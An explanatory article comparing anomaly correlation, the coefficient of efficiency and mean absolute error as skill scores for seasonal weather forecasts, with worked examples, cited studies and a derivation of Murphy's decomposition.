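# Skill scores for seasonal forecasts: anomaly correlation, coefficient of efficiency and mean absolute error compared

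## Seasonal forecasts and what it means for one to have skill

A seasonal forecast predicts how the average weather of a coming month or season will differ from normal. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature, rainfall and sea surface temperature. They verify them by comparing past forecasts with what happened and computing a score. Three common scores are the anomaly correlation, the coefficient of efficiency and the mean absolute error. The same forecasts can look good on one score and worthless on another because each measures a different aspect of forecast quality.

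### What a seasonal forecast predicts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) standard for checking these forecasts, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, defines a seasonal outlook as a description of averaged weather, expressed as a departure from the climate values for that season. Seasons are three-month blocks, such as December to February for the northern winter. The lead time is the gap between the day of issue and the first day of the block, so a winter forecast issued on 1 November has a lead of one month. Such a forecast gives one number, or one set of probabilities, for the whole winter and does not predict the weather on individual days.

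Nobody can forecast the weather of 14 January in November, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in its estimated starting state grow quickly. According to the *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), the manual for the seasonal system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), this limits daily forecasts to about 10 to 15 days, even with a perfect model. Averages over three months can be predicted further ahead because some parts of the Earth system change far more slowly than the air. The ocean is the most important of these, followed by sea ice, snow cover and soil moisture, and all of them change the probability of different kinds of weather around them.

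In *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), Linus Magnusson of ECMWF compared forecasts made up to six weeks ahead with observed temperatures. Even the forecasts made six weeks ahead correctly predicted that western and central Europe would be warmer than normal on average over the four months. But for France, the longer-range forecasts gave little guidance on which weeks would have heatwaves.

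The largest known source of year-to-year predictability is El Niño, a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific, and its cold opposite, La Niña. Forecasters track them with the Niño 3.4 index, which measures how far the sea-surface temperature between 5°N and 5°S and between 170°W and 120°W is from normal. An El Niño under way in November rarely ends by February. For instance, WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* gave a near-100% probability that El Niño conditions would last through January–March 2027. El Niño also affects weather far from the Pacific. *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook*, from the American weather and ocean agency NOAA, forecast a warmer North and a wetter South and East.

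WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) forecast a Niño 3.4 value of about +3.8°C for the season. The latest weekly reading in Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), dated 30 November, was +2.4°C, but this does not yet show that the forecast was wrong. The forecast is for a three-month mean with a peak around December, the reading covers a single week, and the two centres may define "normal" using different years.

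Seasonal forecasts have much less skill outside the tropics. Stockdale, Alves and colleagues (2010) explain in *Understanding and Predicting Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Variability* that natural variability grows towards the middle and high latitudes, while the influence of the tropical ocean fades. In the tropics, natural variability is comparatively low and the air responds fairly directly to the sea beneath it. The predictable part of a season's departure from normal is the signal, and the rest is noise, which usually dominates outside the tropics.

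Stockdale and colleagues collected figures for forecast skill, measured by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two series rise and fall together. A European multi-model system predicted the seasonal Niño 3.4 value three months ahead with a correlation of 0.89 over 1980–2001. But for monthly temperature and rainfall over northern land outside the tropics, an American system's average correlation fell below 0.2 within a month of the start of the forecast.

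Britain is in a zone where seasonal forecasting is difficult. The Met Office's *Winter outlook* for 2026/27 reports an increased chance of cold, but notes that this does not guarantee a severe or snowy season.

### Ensembles, hindcasts and anomalies

Nobody knows the exact state of the ocean and atmosphere on the starting day, so a forecast centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting states. Each run is a member, the set of runs is an ensemble, and their average is the ensemble mean. ECMWF's SEAS5 starts 51 members on the first of every month and runs them for seven months, with random perturbations that represent model errors. The spread among members indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Stockdale and colleagues caution that seasonal ensembles tend to be overconfident, meaning their spread is too narrow for the range of outcomes that occur.

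A model's climate also differs from the real one, and may be too warm in one region and too wet in another. ECMWF notes that this systematic error can be as large as the year-to-year differences in seasonal weather. To estimate the error and how good the model's forecasts are, ECMWF makes hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons run with today's system as if the outcome were unknown. The SEAS5 hindcasts start every month from 1981 to 2016, with 25 members each.

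An invented example illustrates the terms. It uses the mean December–February temperature of one town in north-west Europe over five winters, though a real forecasting centre would use twenty or more.

| Winter | Forecast, ensemble mean (°C) | Observed (°C) | Forecast anomaly (°C) | Observed anomaly (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
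| 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.0 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The town's climatology, its long-term average for the time of year, is 4.5°C. The model's own climatology is 3.7°C, so the model runs 0.8°C too cold. An anomaly is a value minus climatology, and the table measures each series against its own average. If the ensemble mean for the coming winter is 4.1°C, the winter looks cold against the observed climatology, but it is 0.4°C warmer than the model's average. The centre would therefore issue an anomaly of +0.4°C, which corresponds to 4.9°C in this town.

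Climatology also means the forecast that always predicts the long-term average, here 4.5°C every year. The choice of years for that average matters, and a later section discusses it. For the observed values, many studies use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. ECMWF's ERA5 is a common choice. The first data from its successor should appear towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

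### Accuracy, association and skill

Much of the vocabulary of verification comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. His *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit to somebody making a decision. A forecast can have quality without value. *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on verification research (JWGFVR), gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

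Murphy split forecast quality into nine attributes, and comparing the three scores mostly involves association, accuracy and skill. Association is the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations. It is fairly good in the invented town, where the correlation is 0.6. Accuracy is the level of agreement between forecasts and observations. The town's raw forecasts have poor accuracy, with errors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 2.1°C, an average of 1.0°C. Forecasting 4.5°C every year would have given an average error of only 0.8°C.

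Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The comparison matters because some places are simply easy. A small average miss on a tropical island may reflect nothing more than a climate that hardly varies. The usual references are random chance, persistence (the assumption that the latest anomaly will continue) and climatology. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, sets out the general formula:

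$$SS = \frac{A_f - A_r}{A_p - A_r}$$

where $A_f$ is the accuracy of the forecast on some chosen measure, $A_r$ that of the reference and $A_p$ that of a perfect forecast. If the measure is an error, a perfect forecast has $A_p = 0$ and the formula reduces to

$$SS = 1 - \frac{A_f}{A_r}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The town's raw forecasts have a mean absolute error of 1.0°C, compared with 0.8°C for climatology, so their score relative to climatology is 1 − 1.0/0.8 = −0.25. Adding 0.8°C to every forecast removes the cold bias and reduces the error to 0.56°C, which raises the score to +0.30. With mean squared error instead, the score is −0.32 before the correction and +0.32 after it.

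Whether the town's raw forecasts have skill depends on what is meant by skill. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, complains that people often ask whether forecasts have skill without saying "better in what respect?" He argues that, because predictability is so weak, the search for skill is generally a search for some potentially useful information. For forecasts of a single value, he takes this to mean that observed values should rise and fall with the forecasts at least to some degree. The town's forecasts easily pass that test but fail the one in the WMO standard, which scores single-value forecasts by squared error against climatology. Much of the disagreement over seasonal scores arises in this way, with one person using "skill" to mean association and another using it to mean accuracy relative to a reference, though both have calculated correctly.

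Wheatcroft objects to skill scores for a different reason. The formula measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which no forecaster can make because the starting state is never known exactly. A score of 0.3 might therefore be poor, or it might be close to the best achievable. This objection is especially strong for seasonal forecasts, because so much of each anomaly is noise.

Wheatcroft also shows that the score can be biased in small samples. When two systems have independent errors of the same typical size, the squared-error skill score of one against the other should average zero, but its expected value over $N$ forecasts is $1 - N/(N-2)$, or about −0.09 for 24 winters. He prefers the plain difference $A_f - A_r$, which has no such bias. However, a difference in °C is harder to compare between a calm climate and a variable one, and people want skill scores largely to make that comparison.

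### Notation and the three measures

For one place and one season, let $f_i$ be the forecast for year $i$ and $o_i$ the observation, over $n$ years. Unless stated otherwise the forecast is the ensemble mean. Bars denote averages over the $n$ years, and $s_f$ and $s_o$ are the standard deviations of forecasts and observations (dividing by $n$), which measure how much each varies from year to year. Three further quantities recur:

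$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(f_i-\bar f)(o_i-\bar o)}{s_f\,s_o}, \qquad a = \frac{s_f}{s_o}, \qquad b = \frac{\bar f-\bar o}{s_o}.$$

The correlation $r$ measures association. The amplitude ratio $a$ compares the size of the forecast swings with that of the observed ones. The mean bias $b$ is the average forecast minus the average observation, in units of the observed standard deviation, so that biases in Singapore and Siberia can be compared. For the invented town, $s_o$ is 1.0°C and $s_f$ is 0.4°C, so $a = 0.4$, while $r = 0.6$ and $b = -0.8$. The forecasts move in roughly the right direction, but by much too little and around an average that is too cold. The WMO standard calls for forecast centres to provide nearly the same three measures at every grid point, with the bias in physical units.

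The anomaly correlation (ACC) is the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies, and shows whether the two rise and fall together. The coefficient of efficiency (CE) compares the squared error of the forecasts with the variance of the observations to show whether the forecasts beat climatology. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign, in degrees or millimetres.

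### Few cases and low predictability

Verifying 36 winter forecasts takes 36 years, whereas 36 forecasts of the next day's temperature can be verified in 36 days. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so the daily cases carry less information than their number suggests, but evidence about seasonal forecasts still builds up much more slowly. Hindcasts help only partly, because forecast centres seldom judge their systems on years before the 1980s. Observations from before the satellite era are too poor to start the model well.

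Seasonal forecasts provide few cases for measuring skill. Under the WMO standard, a table of three forecast categories against three observed ones (below, near and above normal) generally needs at least 90 pairs of forecast and observation. Collecting that many for one place and one season would take 90 years, so the standard recommends pooling neighbouring grid points or adjacent months.

ECMWF is lengthening the hindcast record with its next system. *Implementation of SEAS6* (Stockdale, 2026) lists hindcasts back to 1961 for four start dates a year, which would give up to 65 years, and a denser set for 1993–2025.

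The shortage is made worse by low predictability, which Mason attributes partly to the climate system itself and partly to imperfect models and sparse observations for starting them. Only the second part can be reduced, through better models and observations. Where the signal is small, the correlations of a good system and a useless one may differ by a few tenths, which is hard to detect in a few dozen winters. Under the usual assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 over 24 winters has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6.

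## Anomaly correlation: the case for asking whether forecast and outcome move together

The anomaly correlation (ACC) measures with a single number whether observations tend to go up when forecasts go up. This is a modest question, and the first to ask when the signal is weak and the record covers only a few dozen seasons. The ACC is based on Pearson's correlation coefficient, which Mason describes as by far the most commonly used skill measure for seasonal forecasts of a single value.

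### Working it out by hand

With $f'_i$ and $o'_i$ for the forecast and observed anomalies in year $i$, each measured from its own average, the earlier formula for $r$ becomes

$$r = \frac{\sum f'_i\,o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum f'^{\,2}_i\;\sum o'^{\,2}_i}}.$$

For the five winters of the invented town, the sums are short enough to do on paper.

| Winter | $f'$ (°C) | $o'$ (°C) | $f'o'$ | $f'^2$ | $o'^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
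| 1 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 5 | +0.2 | +1.5 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 5.00 |

So $r = 1.20/\sqrt{0.80 \times 5.00} = 1.20/2.00 = 0.6$. A product in the fourth column is positive when forecast and outcome fall on the same side of normal, and it is large when both anomalies are large. The denominator is the largest total the products could reach with anomalies of these sizes, so $r$ always lies between −1 and 1.

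### Why anomalies

Correlating raw temperatures instead of anomalies would overstate skill. Suppose a town's monthly averages vary over the year with a standard deviation of 5°C, and individual months depart from those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. A forecaster who predicted the long-term average every month would achieve a correlation of $5/\sqrt{5^2+1.5^2}$, or 0.96, just by knowing that July is warmer than January. Maps have the same problem, since any forecast with warm tropics and cold poles resembles the observed map. Subtracting climatology removes these known patterns. JWGFVR warns more generally that pooling unlike cases can lead to overestimates of skill, and pooling months across the seasonal cycle is one example.

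For one place and one season, however, subtracting the climatology does not change the correlation. The climatology is the same number every year, and the formula subtracts the average anyway, so the town's raw temperatures also give 0.6. Anomalies matter when the calculation pools months or places.

### Several scores under one name

One choice behind any published ACC is what the correlation runs over. In seasonal forecasting it usually runs over years at one place, as in the town example. In daily weather forecasting it usually runs over the points of one map. Forecasters subtract climatology from the forecast and observed maps for a given day at every grid point, then correlate the two patterns. *Performance Evaluation Statistics Applied to Derived Fields of NWP Model Forecasts* (Satyamurty and Bittencourt, 1999) uses this version to measure how similar two maps are beyond what they share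 through the region's climatology.

Anomaly correlation over space is easy to confuse with anomaly correlation over time. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* introduces the ACC as a spatial correlation, then describes seasonal charts with a separate value at every location, each of which must be a correlation over years.

In *Did the ECMWF seasonal forecast model outperform a statistical model*, van Oldenborgh, Balmaseda and colleagues (2003) found that ECMWF's models produced a pattern of El Niño effects on North America, but in a shifted position and with little skill point by point.

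The second choice is which average to subtract. The town's calculation centred each series on its own mean over the sample. The alternative is to subtract a fixed climatology $c$ from both:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_c = \frac{\sum (f_i-c)(o_i-c)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_i-c)^2\;\sum (o_i-c)^2}}.$$

On a map, $c$ differs from point to point. Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, gives this un-centred formula and notes that ECMWF's operational verification uses the centred one, which removes the area mean. The two formulas give similar results when the bias is small.

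In the town example, using the observed climatology of 4.5°C as $c$ changes the forecast anomalies to −1.0, −1.4, −0.8, −0.2 and −0.6°C. The score drops from 0.6 to 0.27 because it now penalizes the model's cold bias. *Verification methods for NWP model output*, a survey of how to check numerical weather prediction (NWP), points out that a score that subtracts the observed climatology from the model's forecasts is not really a correlation coefficient.

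An old climatology can instead raise the score. Suppose the town's observed and model normals both came from an earlier period that was 1°C colder. Most anomalies in both series would then be positive, and the same forecasts would score 0.81. The lecture slides *Verification of climate forecasts* note that, with a warming trend and a fixed base period, forecasting "above normal" every year virtually guarantees a somewhat positive correlation. Until the section on the choice of climatology below, $r$ means the correlation over years, centred on the sample.

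### Adding a constant or changing the scale

If we replace every forecast $f_i$ by $d + k f_i$, where $d$ is any constant and $k$ is positive, the average forecast becomes $d + k\bar f$. The constant $d$ cancels out of the anomalies, and each forecast anomaly is multiplied by $k$. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of $r$ by $k$ (in the denominator, $\sqrt{k^2} = k$), so $r$ does not change.

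If we add 20°C to the town's forecasts and make every anomaly ten times larger, they predict north-west European winters of 17.7 to 29.7°C, yet their correlation with the observed winters is still 0.6. The fixed-climatology version would reveal the extra 20°C, but it too is unaffected when every anomaly from $c$ grows by the same factor.

*Verification methods for NWP model output* illustrates the same property for maps. Let the forecast anomalies along a line of latitude form a sine wave of height $A$, and the observed anomalies a wave of height $B$, displaced by an angle $\lambda$. The heights cancel and the ACC equals $\cos\lambda$. It is 1 when the waves coincide, 0.71 when they are an eighth of a wavelength apart and 0 when they are a quarter apart. (The survey incorrectly gives 0.318 for an eighth of a wavelength.) The survey therefore treats the ACC as a measure of whether weather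 systems are in the right place, and uses the root-mean-square error, the square root of the MSE, for their strength.

### Mason's case for it

Defenders of the ACC regard this insensitivity as an advantage. Mason concedes that climate models often have large biases, but argues that forecasters can in principle correct them easily if they have enough past forecasts to estimate them from, as with the town's 0.8°C. Adding information afterwards about which winters will be mild is much harder. *Verification of climate forecasts* likewise describes the mean bias as easy to correct from hindcasts, the conditional bias as sometimes correctable, and a lack of correlation as the hardest to improve. However, if a model puts the right pattern in the wrong place, a statistical correction of the whole map can raise the correlation too.

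For Mason, correlation is a minimum requirement. He also argues for measuring one attribute at a time, because a score that mixes several can hide useful information. In his example, five forecasts give an 80% chance of a wetter-than-median season and five give 20%. The wet outcome follows three times out of five in the first group and two times out of five in the second. The forecasts point the right way but are much too confident. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.28. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better, so the skill score is −0.12. Mason thinks it "surely incorrect" to conclude that people would be better off without these forecasts. He is right, since a user who read every 80% as 60% and every 20% as 40% would have had probabilities that matched how often the wet outcome occurred.

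There are practical reasons as well. Random guessing has an expected correlation of zero, so $r$ already behaves like a skill score. (A forecast that never changes gives 0/0, and by convention that also counts as zero.) Its square is the share of the observed variance that the forecasts explain. Most people in the field have a feel for what a correlation of 0.5 looks like. And statisticians know how $r$ varies from sample to sample. The transformation

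$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

has a nearly normal distribution, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation, provided that the years are independent and the data are roughly normal.

Van Oldenborgh and colleagues used the correlation of the ensemble mean because it was the simplest measure available and they had only 15 years of forecasts, 1987–2001. They compared two generations of ECMWF's seasonal system with a statistical model fitted to data from 1901 to 1986. For the monthly Niño 3 index (sea-surface temperature in a box somewhat east of the Niño 3.4 region) five months ahead, the newer ECMWF system had a correlation of 0.76 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.83), and the statistical model had 0.61 (0.48 to 0.72). At a lead of two months, the newer system beat the statistical model in 32 of 40 combinations of region and season where El Niño has known effects.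 They warn that any single comparison was too noisy to mean much, so their conclusion rests on the number of combinations in which the newer system did better.

### What a high correlation leaves open

In the same study, the newer system underestimated the strength of the great El Niño of 1997. Correlation cannot detect this kind of error when forecasts are too weak throughout. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses problems of bias, scaling and overconfidence, which they expect post-processing to deal with.

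Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, objected that the square of the ACC measures potential skill, while actual skill may be much lower. The next section shows that $r^2$ is the upper limit of the coefficient of efficiency. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, went further and concluded that correlation alone is not enough to judge firmly how good a forecast is, or which of two is better.

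Mason does not really dispute this. He asks whether a set of forecasts deserves attention, whereas Murphy asks how well it performed. The weak point in Mason's argument is the phrase "in principle". Correcting a bias requires a good estimate of it, and the short records that make $r$ attractive also make such estimates poor. Mason also notes that in practice the correlation and the biases are not usually independent.

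### Kalbarri: three wet summers

Mason's chapter also contains good evidence against his preferred coefficient. He compared forecast and observed rainfall for January to March at Kalbarri, Western Australia, over the 30 years from 1971 to 2000. Each forecast was the mean of 85 runs of an atmospheric model. The correlation was about 0.39, with a 90% interval of 0.08 to 0.64 from a bootstrap, which recomputes $r$ on many random resamplings of the record.

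Without the three wettest years, the correlation fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.23 to 0.40. Those three years account for over half of the total variance, and the wettest two for over 45%, so the forecasts for the other 27 seasons had little influence on the original correlation.

Part of this fall was inevitable, because dropping the extremes reduces the spread of the observations, which lowers the correlation even if the forecasts are equally informative in every year. A rough calculation, assuming that half the variance is lost and that the link between forecast and rainfall is the same in wet and dry years, gives a drop from 0.39 to about 0.29. The observed 0.08 is much lower, but 0.29 is well within its interval. Thirty seasons are therefore too few to distinguish a model with modest skill every year from one that got a few very wet summers right by luck. Also, nobody could have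 known in advance which years would be the wettest and dropped them.

Something similar happens with maps. From the end of 2009, the ACC of ECMWF's main six-day forecasts over the northern hemisphere stayed flat for more than three years, despite a series of upgrades. Thorpe explains the pause with a formula. Call the standard deviation of the anomalies on the map the activity, $ACT$, and assume that the model's activity equals the atmosphere's. Then

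$$\mathrm{ACC} \approx 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{2\,ACT^2},$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Typical values of 53 m for the error and 94 m for the activity (the quantity is the height of a pressure surface) give 0.84, against a reported 0.83. If the error stays the same and the anomalies grow, the ACC rises. The winter of 2009/10 and December 2010 were far more anomalous than usual, which lifted the ACC at the start of the period and made later years look like stagnation. The RMSE, meanwhile, had largely continued to fall. Forecasters have a saying for this, which Thorpe quotes: "ACC likes big anomalies".

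### Ranks and pairs

To avoid the problem at Kalbarri, Mason recommends not using Pearson's coefficient where the data are far from normally distributed, as with rainfall, hurricane counts or the date on which a rainy season begins. He adds that Pearson's $r$ is stricter than his minimum requirement, because it is highest when the observations rise in proportion to the forecasts, while the requirement is only that they rise when the forecasts do.

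Spearman's correlation replaces each value by its rank and then applies the usual formula. *Verification of climate forecasts* gives the example of the values 2, 9, 189, 3, 21 and 7, which become the ranks 6, 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The 189 is now only one rank above the 21, so it can no longer dominate the result. In the invented town, the observed winters run in order from coldest to mildest, while the forecasts have the two coldest swapped and the two mildest swapped, which gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.8.

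Kendall's $\tau$ is based on the share of pairs of winters that the forecasts put in the right order, meaning that the winter with the higher forecast was also the milder one. The town's five winters form ten pairs, and the forecasts order eight of them correctly, all except winters 1 and 2 and winters 4 and 5. The share of correct pairs is $D = 0.8$, so $\tau = 2D - 1 = 0.6$.

Mason likes $D$ because it is easy to interpret as the probability of picking out the larger of two observations. It also helps in interpreting Pearson's coefficient. When forecasts and observations are jointly normal, $D = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to picking the milder of two winters about 60% of the time, and a correlation of 0.6 to about 70%.

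The generalised discrimination score, which Mason developed with Andreas Weigel, extends $D$ to other kinds of forecast, including probabilities for below, near and above normal. It compares every pair of years whose outcomes fell in different categories. For each pair, it calculates the chance that a value drawn from the forecast for the year that turned out wetter would exceed a value drawn from the other year's forecast, given that the two values fall in different categories. The pair counts as a success if that chance is above one half.

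Mason works through an example with ten invented years. In 2004 the forecast gave a 55% chance of above-normal rain, and the season was dry. In 2005 it gave 20%, and the season was normal. The forecasts implied a probability of only 0.20 that 2005 would be the wetter year, which it was, so this pair counts as a failure. Over all the pairs, $D$ is about 0.68. The ranked probability skill score, a standard measure that combines several attributes, is −0.005 for the same ten forecasts, and by that score they appear worthless.

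However, a rank correlation plays down extreme years, and a farmer near Kalbarri may care more about the three wettest summers than about the other 27 together. Any stretching of the forecasts that preserves their order also leaves the score unchanged, so it is insensitive to even more kinds of distortion than $r$ is. Mason advises measuring calibration (whether the forecast amounts and probabilities match what happens) separately.

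### The 0.6 rule

The rule that an ACC below 0.6 is useless, which people often bring to seasonal forecasts from daily weather, applies to the map version of the score. ECMWF considers that below 0.6 the positioning of synoptic-scale features (highs, lows and fronts) no longer has value for forecasting. The ACC of its single unperturbed forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and that of its ensemble mean around day 10. Hirano (1991), in *Medium Range Forecast Model 500MB Forecast Skill Levels*, applied the same limit for "synoptically useful forecasts" at the American weather service, whose model then fell to 0.6 after 7.2 days in the northern winter.

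The 0.6 threshold came from experience. *Verification methods for NWP model output* attributes it to studies of model error, such as one by Grant Branstator in 1986. A climatology forecast has an RMSE equal to the activity, so Thorpe's formula puts the break-even point with climatology nearby, at an ACC of 0.5. More generally, the squared-error skill score against climatology equals $2\,\mathrm{ACC} - 1$, which is 0.2 at an ACC of 0.6, the same figure that the survey takes from Murphy and Epstein. Real forecasts roughly follow this relation. In Hirano's tables for the northern winter of 1983/84, the ACC fell from 0.61 on day 5 to 0.50 on day 6, while the typical error grew from 92% to 105% of climatology's.

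For the sine waves, an ACC of 0.6 corresponds to a displacement of 53 degrees, about a seventh of a wavelength. If successive lows are 4,000 km apart, the forecast misplaces a storm by nearly 600 km.

Even for daily weather, how long a forecast stays above the threshold depends on the variable being scored. Satyamurty and Bittencourt list the threshold as one of three usual criteria, alongside realistic variability and an error no larger than the observed spread. When they applied it to a Brazilian model's forecasts of a cold front, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for four or five days for winds high in the atmosphere, but for a day or less for the convergence of moisture near the ground, which largely determines the rain.

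The break-even correlation of 0.5 does not carry over to seasonal means, because it assumes that forecast anomalies are as large as the observed ones. That is reasonable for a single model run, but an ensemble mean has much smaller anomalies when the signal is weak. At full size, forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 would have a skill score of 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Damped to the right size, the same forecasts would have a skill score of 0.09, which is better than climatology. The need to put a storm in the right place does not carry over either, because a three-month average does not show individual storms.

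Under the 0.6 rule, El Niño forecasts five months ahead would pass, and nearly all forecasts of a European winter would fail, including any that picked the milder of two winters 60% of the time. ECMWF's seasonal charts instead compare the correlation at each location with zero and use dots to mark where the difference is significant at the 95% level. According to the guide, negative values on these charts are often due to sampling error, and users should read them as "no skill".

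## Coefficient of efficiency: the case for scoring the forecast as issued against climatology

A correlation of 0.3 shows that a set of forecasts carries some information, but not whether the forecasts, taken at face value, are more accurate than the long-term average (climatology). A model can be roughly right about which winters will be mild and still be so biased, or exaggerate so much, that its errors are larger than those of climatology. The coefficient of efficiency (CE) compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those of climatology.

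### Definition and range

In the notation used so far,

$$\mathrm{CE} = 1-\frac{\sum (f_i-o_i)^2}{\sum (o_i-\bar o)^2} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s_o^2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the forecasts' squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from forecasting the observed average $\bar o$ every year. Nobody knows that average until the last year is over, and a later section discusses the consequences of using it.

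For the invented town, the squared errors of the raw forecasts add up to 6.60 and the squared observed anomalies add up to 5.00, so CE = 1 − 6.60/5.00 = −0.32. This is the same as the squared-error skill score given earlier for these forecasts.

A perfect forecast has a CE of 1, and a forecast with the same mean squared error as climatology has a CE of 0. Between these values, CE is the share of climatology's mean squared error that the forecasts remove. Because the errors are squared, this share is larger than the proportional reduction in root-mean-square error. At a CE of 0.2, the root-mean-square error is √0.8, or 0.89, of climatology's, a reduction of only 11%. The WMO standard includes the root mean square skill score, $1-\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CE}}$, which gives this reduction directly.

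CE has no lower limit, and strongly negative values are common on maps. They usually occur where the climate hardly varies, which makes the denominator tiny. If a model is 1°C too cold everywhere, the bias lowers CE by 0.11 where winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 3°C, but by 11 where the standard deviation is 0.3°C, as it might be on a tropical island. A few such places can distort an average over the map. Here are five invented grid points for seasonal rainfall, the last in a desert where the model produces drizzle that never falls.

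| Grid point | Observed variance (mm²) | MSE of forecasts (mm²) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 320 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 400 | 340 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 400 | 360 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 400 | 380 | 0.05 |
| 5 (desert) | 1 | 31 | −30 |

The mean CE is −5.9, although the forecasts beat climatology at four points out of five. The median, 0.10, describes the map much better, so people often summarise maps of CE by their median. However, the median doesn't reflect how poor the forecasts are in the worst places, and it would still be 0.10 if the CE in the desert were −3,000.

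The WMO standard avoids the problem by adding up the MSE of the forecasts over all grid points in a region, weighted by area, and dividing the total by the same sum for climatology. For the five points this gives a score of 1 − 1431/1601 = 0.11. The desert no longer matters, but the regions with the most variable climate dominate the result. In a pooled score for northern winter temperatures, Siberia counts for far more than Portugal.

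### From river flow to seasonal forecasts

The score came into wide use through hydrology. Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models Part I*, were concerned with models that turn rainfall into river discharge. Many such models were appearing, and their makers did not always present the results in a way that allowed anyone to compare them. Nash and Sutcliffe proposed a sum of squared differences between computed and observed flow, $F^2$, as an index of disagreement. They also computed the same sum for the mean observed flow, $F_0^2$, which they described as the "no model" value. The efficiency of a model was then

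$$R^2 = \frac{F_0^2-F^2}{F_0^2},$$

the proportion of the initial variance for which the model accounts. Dividing through gives $1-F^2/F_0^2$, which is CE.

The coefficient of efficiency (CE) is a skill score in the general form that Wheatcroft sets out, with squared error as the measure and the observed mean as the reference forecast. Meteorologists call it the mean square skill score (MSSS) or the mean squared error skill score (MSESS), and hydrologists call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). These scores are equal when the reference is the observed mean over the verification period. With another reference, such as the mean of an earlier 30-year period, the MSSS differs from CE.

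The symbol $R^2$ has caused some confusion because Nash and Sutcliffe chose it by analogy with the coefficient of determination, the share of variance that a fitted regression line explains, which is the square of the correlation. A regression line has no bias and the best possible slope on the data used to fit it, so its efficiency there equals the squared correlation. A forecast made in advance may have bias or the wrong slope, so its efficiency can be lower. The town's raw forecasts have a squared correlation of +0.36 and an efficiency of −0.32.

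Nash and Sutcliffe also wanted to know whether an extra component, such as a treatment of snowmelt, was worth its added complexity. They measured this by the share of the remaining error that the new part removes,

$$\frac{R_2^2-R_1^2}{1-R_1^2},$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the model before and after the addition. If the efficiency rises from 0.70 to 0.76, the new part has removed 0.06/0.30, or 20%, of what was left. This is again a skill score, now with the older model as the reference, and it works just as well for two generations of a seasonal forecasting system.

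### Splitting the score into three terms

Murphy (1988) derived a decomposition of squared-error skill scores that shows why a forecast did badly, which a single CE value does not.

Each error consists of the difference between the two anomalies plus the difference between the two averages:

$$f_i-o_i = (f'_i-o'_i)+(\bar f-\bar o).$$

Square this and average it over the years. The cross term is the constant $\bar f-\bar o$ multiplied by the average of $f'_i-o'_i$, which is zero because each set of anomalies averages to zero. That leaves

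$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac1n\sum(f'_i-o'_i)^2+(\bar f-\bar o)^2.$$

Expanding the remaining square produces the variance of the forecasts, the variance of the observations and twice their covariance, which by the definition of the correlation is $r s_f s_o$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = s_f^2+s_o^2-2r s_f s_o+(\bar f-\bar o)^2.$$

Now divide by $s_o^2$. With $a=s_f/s_o$ and $b=(\bar f-\bar o)/s_o$, the right-hand side becomes $a^2+1-2ra+b^2$, and subtracting it from 1 gives

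$$\mathrm{CE} = 2ra-a^2-b^2.$$

Since $(r-a)^2=r^2-2ra+a^2$, the first two terms equal $r^2-(r-a)^2$, so

$$\mathrm{CE} = r^2-(r-a)^2-b^2.$$

This last line is Murphy's decomposition, which is in everyday use. For example, climpred, a software package for verifying climate predictions, computes the score in this form.

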